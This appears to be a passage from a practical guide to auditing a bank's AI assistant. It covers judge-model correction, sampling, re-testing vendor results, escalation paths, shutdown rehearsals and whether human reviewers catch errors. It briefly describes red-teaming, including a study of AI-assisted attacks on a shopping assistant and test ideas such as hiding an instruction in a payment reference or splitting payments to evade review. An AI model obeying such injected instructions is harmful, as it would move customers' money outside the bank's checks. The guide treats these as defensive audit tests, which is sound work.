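*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians developed for medical screening tests, and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. That uncertainty can change the corrected failure rate substantially, from 5.1% if the judge really flags 2% of good conversations to 2.6% if it flags 4%. To estimate the judge's 3% false-flag rate to within one point, people would have to grade about 1,100 good conversations. If they graded a random sample of that size instead,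 they would know the failure rate to within about 1.1 points without using a judge.

Other studies have found the same problem. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of eight models, with one model judging the other. On text questions, the correction needed fewer human grades than direct human grading in only six pairings, and on questions with images it never did. Lee and colleagues found that it saved no human grades with any of seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences, though it did with one judge on an easier benchmark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration samples make corrected rates unstable, and that unrepresentative samples can introduce bias that the usual checks miss.

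The auditor can make better use of the judge by letting it sort the conversations. People then read a random sample from each pile:

| Judge's verdict | Conversations | Read by people | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 100 | 52 | 562 |
| Not flagged | 16,920 | 200 | 2 | 169 |
| All | 18,000 | 300 | 54 | 731, or 4.1% |

The small human-graded sample corrects the large machine-graded one by showing how many flags were false alarms and how many failures the judge missed. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for 300 conversations drawn without the judge's help. That figure is still rough because each of the two failures found among the unflagged conversations stands for about 85 others. The auditor also gets 54 actual failures to examine, instead of the 12 in the plain sample.

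The human grades must come from the same quarter. If the assistant improves next quarter, a smaller share of the judge's flags will be true failures, and an estimate based on the old shares will be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on the judge's two error rates avoids this problem as long as those rates stay the same, so it is the better choice when the auditor has to reuse old human grades.

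### When people and AI agents audit together

A model can also help a human auditor look for failures, describe them and write them up. Park and colleagues tested this in their red-teaming study of a shopping assistant. The 71 participants were students, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, in varying order.

| Task | What the AI agents did | What people did |
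|---|---|---|
| Choosing an attack | Proposed messages to send | Used, edited or ignored them |
| Reading the reply | Nothing | Decided whether to continue |
| Identifying failures | Flagged possible failures, with type and severity | Confirmed or dismissed them |
| Writing the report | Drafted it | Edited and submitted it |
| Combining reports | Grouped them by attack, failure and product | Decided which findings mattered |

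With help, the success rate more than tripled, and students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. Some students said the suggestions gave them ideas they wouldn't have had. Others noticed that they had begun to write attacks in the same style.

The students had the final say on failures and reports, but they often left the agents' work unchanged. When the agent flagged a failure, the students chose the same failure type 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. They rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical severity with the agents' help and 14% without it. They didn't accept everything, though. The agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, while the students counted only 51 attacks as successful.

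The students judged whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted half they could see the agent's opinion as they did so. This may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure, which could explain some of the increase. Park and colleagues suggest that experts who don't know which attacks had AI help could judge the conversations again. The shopping assistant and the agents also ran on models from the same Gemini 2.5 family, so they may have shared blind spots.

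The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to rerun successful attacks after a repair, and to know whether the auditing agents were reliable and up to date. One described the new job as having "to manage the red teaming agents".

At the bank, reviewers should record their own grade and reason before they see the judge's verdict. They can then read the verdict and change their grade, as long as the record keeps both versions. If they see the verdict first, their agreement with the judge is poor evidence that the judge is right.

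## Checking the organisation's own test results

Before the bank approved its assistant on 12 March, the product team asked it 1,000 questions and reported that it had answered 93.3% of them correctly. The team is reporting on its own work, so the auditor needs to check this result before accepting it as evidence, just as they would check the claim that staff review every large payment.

### Re-performing the test

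Re-performance means repeating the organisation's work independently and comparing the results. The auditor asks for the questions, the answer key, the assistant's saved replies, the grades and the settings. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, shows how much there is to disclose, including the general test parameters, the prompt templates, the rules for extracting an answer from a reply and the instructions for models that grade. The auditor also asks how many questions the team started with. If it had started with 1,040 and dropped 40 because the assistant returned an error, 933 correct answers would be 93.3% of the remaining questions but 89.7% of the original set.

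The auditor keeps a dated copy of all this, because reported figures can change. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of the figures for its new model and kept changing others after the launch.

Next, the auditor compares the tested version with the versions in use. The team tested the February model, so its report isn't evidence about any conversation after the switch on 18 May. The answer key can go out of date too. This one dates from March, when an overdraft still cost 9 euros. If the auditor repeated the test in July with the old key, the assistant would quote the old fee from its outdated schedule and get full marks.

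The saved replies allow an easy first check. Someone outside the product team regrades 200 of them, which exposes lenient grading without any new output from the assistant. The auditor then asks the assistant the same 200 questions, using the February model if the supplier still offers it, and compares the results question by question.

Some answers will change when the test is repeated, even if the team did everything right, so the auditor runs the 200 questions five times. Suppose the assistant gets 184, 189, 186, 183 and 188 right, an average of 93%. That would make the bank's figure credible for that version, although a team that reported only its best run could have claimed 94.5%. IMDA recommends looking at the average, lowest and highest scores.

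Consistency on individual questions also matters. If the assistant answered 170 of the 200 questions correctly in every run, eight wrongly in every run and the other 22 correctly only in some runs, it is dependable on only 85% of them. More runs won't make up for a small test set, though, because they provide no information about questions that aren't in it.

A high score can also come from tuning the application to the test. If engineers repeatedly adjust the application's instructions and retest it on the same questions, it may end up better at those questions than at others. They may also have copied some of the questions into the instructions as examples. The auditor searches the instructions and the document store for test questions, including reworded ones, and checks the change records for edits that followed a failed test.

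The auditor also writes new questions of the same kinds and difficulty. If the assistant gets 277 of 300 right (92.3%), there is no sign of a leak, but the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a small advantage could go unnoticed. Artificial Analysis ran a similar check on its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The two sets of scores also matched closely from model to model, which is evidence against the average hiding one model that had trained on the public questions.

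Another safeguard is to test the model on recent material. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI built a new test from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because it was concerned that its model's exposure to older ones had affected its test results. The bank could likewise build a test from last month's customer questions.

### A test set unlike the real questions

The bank's result could pass all these checks and still be misleading. The product team classed 900 of its test questions as easy, meaning that a single passage in the documents answers them, and 100 as hard, meaning that they need several documents or details of the customer's situation. The auditor draws 400 customer questions at random from the log, classifies them by the same definition, and finds that 30% are hard, compared with 10% in the test.

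| | Correct answers | Share of the test set | Share of customers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 93.3% | 85.9% |

The overall figures are weighted averages:

Test set: 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 60% = 93.3%

Customers' questions: 0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 60% = 85.9%

The share of questions without a correct answer rises from 6.7% to 14.1%, although the assistant is the same. This is probably the most important fault to look for in an organisation's test report, because it can occur even when everyone involved has worked honestly and carefully.

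The corrected figure is still uncertain. The 60% comes from only 100 hard questions and has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. That uncertainty alone means overall accuracy could be between 83% and 89%. The bank would learn more from testing 300 more hard questions than from repeating all 900 easy ones.

The accuracy of 85.9% and the failure rate of 1.36% in the sampled conversations are compatible because they measure different things. The product team counts a question as correct only if the assistant answers it fully. The bank's three criteria cover fewer subjects and don't treat a hand-over as a failure. The auditor should confirm from the team's grades that hand-overs and incomplete answers on subjects outside the bank's criteria explain the difference.

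Test sets are often too easy because of how people write them. IMDA suggests generating questions from the application's own documents, by hand or with software. That is quick, but every question then has an answer in the documents. Customers ask about things the documents leave out, put two questions in one message and get product names wrong. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a British government blog post, warns that AI systems may work well in a lab but fail in real-world conditions. The same doubt applies to the 90% that the Canadian tax agency's chatbot scored before its release.

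Reweighting can't correct for subjects that the test barely covers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of an Australian government standard, recommends tracing test cases to requirements and risks to find gaps. At the bank, the auditor finds that only 40 of the 1,000 questions concern complaints or hardship. That is far too few to check whether failures stay within the bank's 1% limit, even though IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic.

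### What public model scores can contribute

The bank's file also contains published scores for the model it rents. One of them looks especially relevant to an auditor. The AA-Omniscience benchmark includes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

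Results for leading models in autumn 2026 varied widely. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
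| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all the questions. A model can therefore answer most questions correctly and still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2, the benchmark's leader, answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model can also keep its rate low by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

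These results can help the bank choose a model. If two candidates do equally well on the bank's own questions, the one that guesses less is probably safer when a customer asks about a loan that the documents don't mention. The bank should look up the results for the setting it intends to use, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Independent scores also help check suppliers' advertising. According to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI promoted the model as the most intelligent in its range, but two independent testers found no major advance, although it hallucinated significantly less.

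None of these percentages is the failure rate of the bank's assistant. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The models answer from memory, while the bank's assistant works from documents and can call a colleague. Using documents and colleagues can prevent many guesses, but it also creates errors that a memory test can't detect. For example, even a model with a hallucination rate of zero on this test could have quoted the old overdraft fee.

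Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result, though the models hadn't changed. An auditor comparing models should therefore use scores from the same version of the question set.

Artificial Analysis also lists τ³-Banking, a benchmark in which agents search a large collection of documents and use tools to solve banking customers' problems. This is much closer to what the bank's assistant does, but the benchmark uses its own documents and tools instead of the bank's. To measure the assistant's failure rate, someone has to test it with the bank's documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test of this kind, on a search assistant at Singapore Airlines.

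### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government agency IMDA, began a larger trial of such outside tests, pairing 17 organisations that ran generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the rules. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application. The tests had to cover the application itself, not only the underlying model, and examine its behaviour rather than compliance with procedures.

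Twelve of the applications served staff and five served the public or other outside users. The organisations worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. They chose tests to suit each use:

| Application | Tester | Examples of what the tester measured |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered's drafts of emails to wealthy clients | PwC | Invented or contradictory statements; how similar the drafts were when the inputs stayed the same |
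| Changi Airport's chatbot | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Harmful content; refusals of questions it should have answered |
| MIND Interview's screening of job candidates | Fairly | Differences in outcome by sex and race |
| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigations | Resaro | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and three struggled to get repeatable results. Only five used standard benchmarks, which suited testing for general risks such as toxic content but not checking the accuracy of answers from an organisation's own documents.

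The foundation advises testing the risks that matter for the particular use, budgeting for the creation of test data, looking inside the application, and using model judges with care. Tests of Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports show why looking inside helps. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a specialist's. It then checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the recommendation under the medical guideline. If the model overlooked a polyp but still recommended the right follow-up, checking only the recommendation would not reveal the mistake.

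The pilot provides evidence about testing methods but not about how often applications fail, because the organisers didn't seek access to the test results. If an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, an auditor needs to test about 92,000 prompts for a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing 10,000 gives only a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A guest article in the pilot's report wrongly says that about 10,000 are enough for 99.99% confidence, and IMDA later repeated the error in a footnote.

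IMDA built its Starter Kit on the pilot. The 2025 draft covered four risks, and version 1.0, published in January 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, adds bias in decisions as a fifth. In the kit, IMDA tells organisations to set thresholds before they test and to document their reasons for any later change. One example in the kit is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies with 1,600 prompts. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation whatever the overall score. The bank could apply the same two rules to its assistant.

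Singapore AISI has since adapted the Starter Kit's process for whole AI systems, including agents. A successor programme, which began in July 2025, continues to pair organisations with testers and appears in OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### Old tests or new ones

Repeating an old test is enough if the auditor only wants to know whether its result was correct or still holds, but to assess new risks, the auditor has to ask new questions.

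| Situation at the bank | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| Same version, and a test set that resembles customers' questions | A re-run of part of the old test |
| The supplier has replaced the model | The whole old test on the new version, with an updated answer key |
| The engineers tuned the assistant on the test questions | New questions of the same kinds |
| Complaints concern a subject that the test leaves out | New questions on that subject |
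| The assistant gets a tool for changing addresses | The old test, new tests of the tool, and adversarial tests |

IMDA recommends repeating the same benchmarks after a significant change, including the introduction of a new feature. Repeating them will show whether the change broke something that used to work. But the old questions can't test a feature that didn't exist when the team wrote them, so when a feature is added, the auditor should ask for results from both the old benchmarks and new tests that cover the feature.

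Adversarial tests are worth their cost when somebody could profit from making the application fail, or when a rare failure would do serious harm. Both are true of an assistant that prepares payments. Testers could try to get it to split a large payment among several new payees, so that each part stays below the 1,000-euro limit for review. They could also hide an instruction in the reference text of an incoming payment and see whether the assistant follows it. If the bank already had an AIUC-1 certificate, the auditor could first read the results of the adversarial tests done for the certificate, and commission new tests only for what those had left out.

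Standard attacks are a reasonable start. In the Singapore pilot, the British firm Advai used several hundred of them on CheckMate, a service that checks WhatsApp messages for scams. It then added 386 prompts that people had written for the service, using techniques such as doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA concludes that these tailored tests were essential for uncovering weaknesses specific to the service. For a staff tool that finds the canteen menu, rerunning fifty old questions after each change of model would probably be enough.

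## Testing the escalation paths

The bank's criteria don't count a hand-over as a failure, because the bank assumes that an employee will then help the customer. The auditor has to test that assumption and check what happens when someone discovers a fault in the assistant or the assistant does serious damage. Each of these situations needs its own escalation path, a route to someone with the authority to act. The time limits in the table are invented.

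| What the auditor checks | From the conversation to a human | From a discovered fault to the assistant's owner | From a serious incident to executives, regulators or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer asks for a person, reports fraud, disputes a charge or is in distress | An employee, customer or alert reports a wrong answer | Many customers lose money, or the assistant acts outside its limits |
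| Time limit | Three minutes | One working day to confirm the fault | One hour to reach somebody who can stop the assistant |
| Staffing | Enough people at the busiest hours and on Sundays | A named owner and a deputy | An executive on call day and night |
| Recipient's authority | Can block an account or pause a loan | Can change the instructions and documents | Can switch off the assistant without asking anyone |
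| Record left | Times of the request and pick-up, and the outcome | The report, cause, affected customers and repair | Who decided what and when, and whom the bank notified |

Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. If an employee takes over a hardship conversation within a minute but can't grant a pause in loan payments, the customer still has to wait for someone who can.

### Missed hand-overs

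The assistant handed over 6,000 of the quarter's 200,000 conversations to a human. The auditor reads a random 200 of the 6,000 and judges that 150 (75%) needed a human, which suggests that about 1,500 of the hand-overs were unnecessary. This result alone doesn't establish that the assistant hands over too readily, because hand-over records omit every customer who needed a human and never got one.

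The auditor therefore also reads a random 400 of the other 194,000 conversations and finds four that should have gone to a human. That is 1%, which implies about 1,940 missed hand-overs in the quarter:

| | Needed a human | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Not handed over | 1,940 | 192,060 | 194,000 |
| Total | 6,440 | 193,560 | 200,000 |

The assistant caught 4,500 of the 6,440 conversations that needed a human, or about 70%. Three in ten customers who needed a person didn't get one, even though these misses made up only 1% of all conversations.

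The estimate is rough because each of the four missed conversations stands for 485 others. The 95% interval for four out of 400 runs from about 0.27% to 2.5%, or 530 to 4,930 missed hand-overs. The assistant therefore caught between 48% and 89% of the conversations it should have handed over. The uncertainty in the 75% adds only about two points either way. If the auditor read 1,600 conversations and found 16 misses, the range would narrow to between 59% and 80%.

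Even the 70% is too high if customers give up while they wait. If one in ten left the queue before an employee answered, only 4,050 of the 6,440 reached a human, or 63%. The auditor should count a hand-over as complete only when the contact centre's records show that an employee answered.

The manager might respond to the 1,500 unnecessary hand-overs by making the assistant hand over less often. That would probably increase misses, which are worse. An unnecessary hand-over takes an employee a few minutes, while a missed fraud report can cost a customer her savings.

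### Planted conversations

Four misses are also too few to show which kinds of request the assistant fails to recognise. The auditor can find out by holding test conversations that clearly need a human and counting how many reach one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers in a similar way, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Knowing the total, Litvak could calculate that the best system caught 71% and the worst 30%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the bank's auditor can do so by including a few conversations that sound alarming but don't need a human.

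| Planted conversation | What the tester writes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Can't sleep, and sees no way of ever repaying the loan | An employee trained in hardship cases takes over |
| Fraud report | Sent 900 euros to a caller who claimed to be from the bank | The fraud desk takes over and can block the account |
| Request for a person | Asks to talk to somebody, without using the word "human" | The assistant hands over at the first request |
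| Disputed charge | Doesn't recognise a card payment | An employee opens a dispute and gives a reference number |
| False alarm | Asks how to spot a fraudulent email | The assistant answers and doesn't hand over |

Suppose the auditor plants ten conversations of each kind, some at night and on Sundays. The assistant hands over all ten requests for a person, nine fraud reports, eight disputed charges and five conversations about distress. The overall handover rate of 80% can't be compared with the 70% for real customers, because the auditor chose the mix. The five distress conversations it missed are more useful, because the auditor can read them to see which wording the assistant failed to recognise.

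Planted conversations can upset employees and take their time away from customers, so the auditor needs some safeguards:

- The bank tells contact-centre staff that tests will take place during the quarter, but not when.
- The tester uses test accounts and no real customer's details.
- As soon as an employee picks up a conversation about distress, the tester reveals the test, before anybody calls the police or an ambulance.
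- The contact centre's manager can stop the tests if real customers are waiting too long.
- The bank doesn't use the results to discipline individual employees.

### The US tax service's chat applications

In June 2026 TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, published an audit of the chatbot and live chat run by the IRS unit that collects overdue taxes. Taxpayers can move from the chatbot to a live chat with an employee. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI, but an auditor would check a generative chatbot's hand-overs in much the same way. The audit did not cover the unit's telephone voice bots. TIGTA did the work from August 2024 to September 2025, using chat statistics from February 2023 to December 2024.

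The IRS had made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked. In the statistics, 54% of 635,684 chats ended unresolved. In 136,838 of them, the taxpayer abandoned the chat before reaching an employee. Another 127,288 broke off, and in 81,377 the employee told the taxpayer to phone instead. The IRS leaves abandoned chats out of its own analysis, which lowers the unresolved share to 42% but excludes the people who were never handed over to an employee. Even a "resolved" chat may have ended with a referral to another part of the IRS. TIGTA warned that all these counts were unreliable, partly because of the missing and duplicate outcome codes.

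Some taxpayers reached an IRS employee who could answer general questions but couldn't give them information about their own account. At first, taxpayers could prove their identity only by selecting the right options in the chatbot before the live chat began. In March 2025 the IRS began testing a link that employees can send during the chat so that taxpayers can prove their identity then, although managers worried that employees would wait 15 to 20 minutes while taxpayers created an online account.

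The statistics also showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, when the software was supposed to allow three. IRS technicians suspected that employees weren't closing finished chats. To check for real overlaps, TIGTA identified 253 employees who might have handled several chats at once and read the transcripts for 40 of them. It confirmed overlaps for 24 (60%), of whom 12 had at least one identity-checked chat open at the same time as another chat. An employee in that position could send one taxpayer's details to another. TIGTA chose the 40 by judgment from records that suggested overlaps, so the 60% rate doesn't apply to the whole workforce.

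The auditors also tested the chatbot. They tried 206 routes through its menus and found 29 inadequate responses (14%), some with broken links. The chatbot failed on 44 of the 53 keywords they typed (83%), and sometimes replied with programming code. After each session, it asked two survey questions and displayed the message "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

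The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations:

| Recommendation | The IRS's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the chat data are accurate and complete | Will identify options |
| 2. Set performance measures | Will evaluate possible measures |
| 3. Correct the calculation of how long chats take | Will look for the cause with the supplier |
| 4. Require exactly one outcome code per chat | Introduced new codes in January 2026; will evaluate further changes |
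| 5. Survey live-chat users and assess the results | Will evaluate survey options |
| 6. Let chatbot users write comments | Has asked the supplier for the change |
| 7. Assess employees' performance in live chats | Reports that it now does |
| 8. Write rules for managing live chat | Reports that it has |
| 9. Repair the chatbot's links and answers, and let Spanish speakers type questions | Reports that it repaired the links and answers; has asked the supplier for the Spanish search box |

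The IRS counted four of the nine recommendations as already implemented. But asking a supplier for a search box doesn't mean there is a working one, and the public record of recommendations from TIGTA (2026) listed the ninth as open. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, has also recommended measuring service quality, not just whether a taxpayer reached an agent or a bot, but the IRS adopted that recommendation only in part.

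### From a discovered fault to its owner

At the bank, the auditor reads the contact centre's notes and finds that employees had corrected the old overdraft fee for 31 customers, starting in April. None of the employees reported it to the assistant's owner. The fault form has categories for the website, the app and the card system, but none for the assistant.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' health service had a similar gap. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The department's inspector general considered this urgent enough to publish before finishing the review, but made no recommendations at that point.

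The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It covers two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools in an internal app, and 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The department's AI leaders compared the tools to a search engine and did not classify them as high-impact, so they didn't require the testing and monitoring they required for an AI scribe with a similar function. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that may end up in a patient's record.

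The health service's safety-reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that AI caused no errors, because the form had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which notes an AI tool had helped to write. A safety manager might also file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the tool. The review relied on documents and interviews, so it doesn't show how often the tools harmed patients either.

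VA OIG made three recommendations: define the permitted clinical uses and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to the existing patient-safety programmes. The department agreed in principle with the first and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. It had already given patient-safety staff a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

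The bank's auditor should likewise be suspicious of an empty fault register. A simple test is to have a contact-centre employee report a wrong answer and see how long the report takes to reach the owner.

An older case shows who is responsible when a fault isn't fixed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare and applied for the refund, but didn't get it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

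In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline hadn't explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on that. The decision doesn't bind a European court, but the bank would be unwise to answer a customer's complaint about the overdraft fee by pointing to the correct schedule elsewhere on its website.

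### Serious incidents and shutdown

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets rules for the third path. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. After a serious incident it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider's own deadlines for reporting to the authorities:

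- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These are maximum periods, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an incident report that sits in a deployer's inbox for 12 days could leave the provider with only three days. The bank's assistant isn't high-risk, so the auditor takes the bank's deadlines from banking and data protection law, but the same delay could make the bank miss those too.

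A written shutdown procedure may fail on the night somebody needs it, so the auditor asks the bank to rehearse:

1. On a Sunday morning, the auditor tells the contact centre that the assistant has started preparing payments to the wrong people.
2. The auditor records how long it takes to reach somebody with authority to stop it.
3. That person decides whether to switch off only the payment tool or the whole assistant.
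4. An engineer carries out the decision, and testers check the website and the app separately.
5. The auditor checks what happened to open conversations and half-prepared payments, and whether customers see another way to get help.
6. The bank restarts the assistant after a named person has approved it.

Suppose the contact centre takes 50 minutes to reach the executive on call, inside the one-hour limit. The engineer then switches off the assistant on the website in four minutes, but it keeps running in the app because the app has a separate switch that isn't in the procedure. The bank would much rather find this out in a rehearsal than during a real incident.

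The bank should try steps 3 to 6 on a test copy first. The live rehearsal can then last ten minutes at a quiet hour, with an engineer ready to restore the service. Any payment already under way should either go through in full or stop before any money moves, and the payment hold must stay on throughout.

The rehearsal should also establish who would answer customers during a shutdown. The assistant holds about 2,200 conversations a day and hands 66 of them to the contact centre. If the bank shut it down for a week, the contact centre could face more than 30 times its usual number of chats. An executive who knows this may hesitate to shut it down. The decision would be easier if the bank had a web page ready with current fees and card services, or could switch off only the assistant's payments function.

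### Whether human reviewers catch errors

The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
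- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. IAPP reports that companies often produce an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who should oversee the system, but an auditor needs to know whether those people notice errors.

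A study of 86 deployed agent systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. Yet people often miss errors when nothing alerts them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks the code passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect, and participants fixed it in only 28 (39%). In 79% of the failures, they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), so time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence was.

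Experts miss errors too. Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct it adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 46% when it suggested the wrong one. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

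The problem is older than AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. In another trial, short training courses helped only modestly, so an afternoon's course on automation bias is unlikely to solve the problem at a bank.

Other results are much better. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on such software. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six doctors removed an invented passage about treatment that nobody had given, but this result rests on that single passage. Reviewers probably do better when they already know what the text should contain, as a doctor does after dictating a note. Most of the research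 uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so auditors can't assume that any of these percentages hold at the bank's payment desk.

The auditor can measure the desk's own catch rate. Over several weeks, the auditor mixes 30 faulty test payments in with the real ones waiting for approval. In some, the payee differs from the one the customer named, and in others the conversation shows that a stranger is telling the customer what to do. The money would go to an account the bank owns, so nobody loses money if a reviewer approves one by mistake. If reviewers stop 18 of the 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%.

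The auditor then looks at how the reviewers worked. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, cites research arguing that having a clinician present isn't enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. At the bank, the log might show that reviewers approved most of the missed payments within ten seconds, after reading only the assistant's summary. The bank could then put the customer's own messages on the reviewer's screen, allow more time for each payment, and repeat the test with new cases.

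## Reporting the findings and signing off

By the end of August, the bank's auditor has found payments that skipped review, a model nobody approved, an outdated fee schedule and customers who never reached a person. The auditor writes findings so the product team knows what to repair, and a conclusion so the board and any retailer thinking of offering the same assistant know whether the assistant met its criteria.

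### Writing a finding

A finding usually has four parts, which Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for performance auditors, calls criteria, condition, cause and effect. "Condition" means what the auditor observed. Many reports add the action that management has agreed to take, and a report template in the IIA's *Audit Reporting* (2026) links each finding to its impact and an action plan. The finding on missed hand-overs could read like this:

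| Part | Missed hand-overs (severity: high) |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The bank's procedure: the assistant passes a conversation to an employee if the customer asks for a person, reports fraud, disputes a charge or is in distress |
| Observation | Of a random 400 conversations that the assistant kept, four should have gone to an employee. This implies about 1,940 in the quarter (95% interval: 530 to 4,930). The assistant also kept five of ten test conversations about distress |
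| Cause | The instructions list words that trigger a hand-over but don't describe distress. The product team's release test counted every hand-over as a wrong answer |
| Consequence | A customer in distress may miss a pause in loan payments, and a fraud victim may lose money before anyone blocks the account. The auditor did not measure actual losses |
| Agreed action | By 30 September, the assistant's owner rewrites the instructions and adds 100 conversations that need a hand-over to the release test. The contact centre calls the four customers this week |

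The procedure allows no exceptions, so four missed conversations are enough to establish the finding. Managers can use the estimate of 1,940 to judge how large the problem is.

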